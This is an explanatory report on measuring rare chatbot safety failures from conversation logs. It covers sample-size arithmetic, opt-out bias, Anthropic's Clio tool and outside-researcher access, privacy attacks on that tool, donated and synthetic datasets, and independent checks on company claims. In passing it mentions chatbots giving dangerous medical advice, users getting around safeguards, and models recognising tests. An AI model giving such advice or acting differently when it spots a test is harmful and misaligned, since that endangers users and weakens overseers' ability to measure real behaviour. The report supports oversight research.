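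Outsiders can make similar but less accurate forecasts from public data. When Williams and colleagues used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

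### How many conversations it takes to find a rare failure

If a chatbot tells a user to stop taking steroid tablets at once, which can be dangerous, in an average of one in 100,000 conversations, a random sample of 100,000 conversations has a 37% chance of containing no such failure (0.99999 multiplied by itself 100,000 times). To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, a researcher needs about 300,000 conversations, or three divided by the failure rate.

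Missing data make this harder if the people affected are more likely to withhold their chats. If 60% of all users withheld their chats at random, the failure would be just as common in the remaining chats, and the researcher could draw more of them. But people with serious illnesses may be especially likely to refuse. If 60% of the affected conversations are missing and nearly all the others remain, the apparent rate falls from 1 to 0.4 in 100,000.

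| Conversations examined | Chance of seeing no failure, complete data | Chance of seeing no failure, 60% of affected conversations withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% | 96% |
| 100,000 | 37% | 67% |
| 300,000 | 5% | 30% |
| 1,000,000 | under 0.01% | 2% |

The researcher would now need about 750,000 conversations for a 95% chance of finding the problem, and would have no way of knowing that. Opt-outs can cause the same selection bias in medical research, but here the bias can hide the problem altogether.

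Measuring how often a failure happens is also harder than finding one. Three cases in 300,000 conversations are consistent with a true rate of about 0.2 to 2.9 in 100,000. Nobody can read 300,000 conversations, so an automated grader has to find the cases. If it wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, it will produce about 300 false alarms alongside the three real failures, and somebody has to read the flagged conversations to tell them apart.

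Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, in an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, requests that broke the company's election rules made up about 0.002%. If that percentage applies to the whole sample, about five conversations broke the rules, and finding eight in the next week's sample would not be good evidence that misuse was rising.

Some failures are too rare for even the largest studies to detect reliably. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of one million. The chance of catching it is about 10%. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still produce about ten such failures daily.

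Researchers can reduce the sample they need by searching where failures are likely and then correcting for the uneven sampling. *State of the Prompt*, a Rutgers University study of ChatGPT chats shared by volunteers, found that health was the main subject of 10.2% of conversations. If all the dangerous replies about tablets occurred in such conversations, a researcher who sampled only those would need about 30,000 conversations instead of 300,000. But someone must first sort all the conversations by subject, and only the company can do that for its own logs.

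Another solution is to estimate how likely each prompt is to produce a bad answer, even if it has not yet produced one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the sample of prompts grows. They could forecast failures in up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. These forecasts still depend on the test prompts resembling what people will ask.

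### Automated summaries and outside questions

Anthropic studies its logs with a tool called Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Claude reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wants, leaving out identifying details. Software converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, groups similar answers, and drops groups with too few conversations or users. Another model writes a title and short description for each remaining group, and a final model grades the descriptions for privacy. Ruth's question might end up in a group called "advice on recovering from surgery". Nobody would see her words, only the group's description and size.

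In 2026 Anthropic let outside researchers use the tool to study their own questions. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, and laboratories at Stanford and Oxford each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford team found that people delegated consequential tasks, such as work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of the conversations, whereas earlier research had suggested that they mostly kept such tasks for themselves. Anthropic could review the results for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and details that would help people misuse Claude, but it could not block a finding for being embarrassing.

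The outside researchers could not read the conversations behind a result, so errors were hard to catch. They first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the tool's answers with the text. Some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's conversations, which are less casual. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) discloses that the company removed all results for one question from the Oxford study because it suspected the wording had caused the tool to give wrong answers.

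The tool also tends to exaggerate harm. If a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong even in a harmless one. Anthropic advises against using the groups to estimate how common a harm is, and recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories instead.

Requiring a minimum group size protects individuals but also hides rare failures. With a minimum of 50 conversations, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would need a sample of about five million to form its own group. Anthropic also removed some descriptions of how people had got around its safeguards, which affected less than 5% of the conversations in each study. That is a sensible precaution, but researchers who study misuse would want those descriptions.

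Anthropic had outside experts test whether the published results exposed anyone. A team at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users and failed, though it linked one group to a popular open-source project. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of the tool on invented medical chats and found that its layers of protection could fail together and reveal private information. *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's original description of the tool, had acknowledged that risk.

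Anthropic considers an attack on the real system possible but too difficult to be worth the effort. Annamalai and colleagues reply that publishing results and admitting more researchers will give more people a reason to try, and that the Imperial audit did not consider such people. They want a formal mathematical guarantee of privacy, which some other systems offer. One such guarantee, differential privacy, which Facebook used for its link data, would hide a failure that happened to only one person. Anthropic's response to the audit, a much higher minimum number of users per group, would hide it too.

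### Visitors, donors and invented conversations

A company could instead invite outside researchers to read the conversations themselves. A researcher might join the staff for six months under a confidentiality agreement and separate the real failures from the false alarms in the flagged conversations. However, the company would choose the researcher, and nobody else could repeat the work.

A secure environment with output checks, like the one UK Biobank plans, would give more people access. No chatbot company seems to offer one. The National Internet Observatory's *For Researchers* describes a related arrangement in the United States. About 10,000 volunteers have let the project collect their browsing data since 2022, and scientists submit proposals to analyse the data within a privacy-preserving framework. The project plans to add data on generative AI use.

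Output checks would suit a table of failure rates, but safety researchers often need quotations that show why a model failed and misuse detectors trained on the logs. The checks would work less well for quotations, which might identify their writers, and a detector would be as hard to check as Foresight.

People can also donate their own conversations, so researchers don't need the company to share them. Rutgers University recruited 73,852 Americans who shared a year of ChatGPT conversations, and has analysed 3.4 million of those conversations. If donors' chats are typical, that sample would contain about 34 cases of a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. Rutgers publishes only aggregate figures, and these can vary widely with the definition used. Health was the main subject of 10.2% of conversations, but a broader count that included emotional support came to 22%.

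*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) uses de-identified ChatGPT and Gemini histories from a company that pays people to share them. Because donors choose what to share, they may leave out the conversations that worry safety researchers most. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) notes that people may also change how they use a chatbot once they know that someone is studying them.

Sets of donated transcripts on sensitive subjects can also shrink quickly when researchers filter them. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 transcripts from Replika and Character.AI, two AI companion services, but only 145 were left after the researchers removed very short transcripts and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity. Those 145 show how companions respond to vulnerable people on services that outsiders otherwise cannot examine, but they cannot show how often a rare failure occurs.

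Finally, researchers can write artificial conversations and publish them freely. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) built a test from about 3.2 million WildChat conversations. Keeping only English ones and removing duplicates left 1,442,077, of which a model classified 560,969 as casual conversation. After further filtering, *EUDAIMONIA* rewrote some of the remaining requests to cover more kinds of harm. The result is more realistic than prompts invented from scratch, but it does not show how often real users make such requests, and a model may still recognise it as a test.

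### Whether outsiders can check the companies' claims

Many researchers argue that privacy limits leave the public dependent on what AI companies choose to report. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes Anka Reuel of Stanford on the companies' reports about chatbot use: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Reuel helps lead the AI Observatory, which pooled 24,521 conversations from seven existing datasets whose users had consented. A sample of that size would have a 78% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations.

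There is some evidence that company reports leave things out. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) found no mention of erotic content in recent reports by two companies. Independent data can also give different results. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (*What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, 2026) surveyed a representative sample of American workers and concluded that studies of chat logs tend to assign conversations to generic activities that many occupations share. A log might show someone editing a letter without showing that she is a nurse. These examples concern what people use chatbots for, so they do not show that any company has concealed a safety failure. But an error in the data Facebook gave academics went unnoticed until an outsider compared the data with another source.

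*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that ordinary measures, such as whether customers return or finish a task, show whether a product meets the company's goals but not whether it helps users check its answers. This is a response to companies that say they have more data than anyone else and already monitor their products.

Companies have reason to be cautious about sharing chatbot conversations because users consider them sensitive. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), a survey of 300 American ChatGPT users, 82% rated what people tell chatbots as sensitive or very sensitive, a higher share than for emails or social media posts. Nearly half had discussed their health with ChatGPT. A careless release could expose these people, as AOL's release of search logs exposed Thelma Arnold, and make companies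 reluctant to share data again. It could also lead more users to refuse to let their chats be used for training, which would leave companies with less data for their own safety work, because tests like OpenAI's use only chats from people who have not refused.

In the same survey, informed consent and anonymisation affected how acceptable people found the sharing of their chats, so objecting to a careless release does not mean objecting to all research. Most critics also don't need a public archive to check a company's claims. An independent team could write a grader, the company could run it on all its logs, and the team could then read a sample of flagged and unflagged conversations in a secure environment.

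Anthropic accepts much of the critics' argument. It has written that real oversight needs outside researchers who ask their own questions and publish independently, and that neither company reports nor public datasets are enough. But the pilot was slow and expensive, and Anthropic has not decided how far to expand it. It also chose partners it already knew, which was reasonable for a first attempt, but a researcher it distrusts might be the most likely to find a problem.

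OpenAI's forecasts offer a narrower check. If a company publishes the failure rates it expects before a release and the rates it measures afterwards, anyone can see how far off the forecast was. Outsiders still cannot tell whether the company's graders missed failures both times.

The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a search engine, so vetted researchers may eventually have a legal right under EU law to some of its data. Meanwhile, people can collect chats even if a company refuses access. *sharetrawl*, a dataset updated weekly, had 244,484 conversations from nine platforms by September 2026, all from links that users had made public. Its makers say other public collections lag six to 12 months behind current use and often remove harmful answers, which safety researchers need to see. *sharetrawl* keeps those answers and is ten times the size of the AI Observatory's collection. But some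 users may not have known that strangers could read their conversations.
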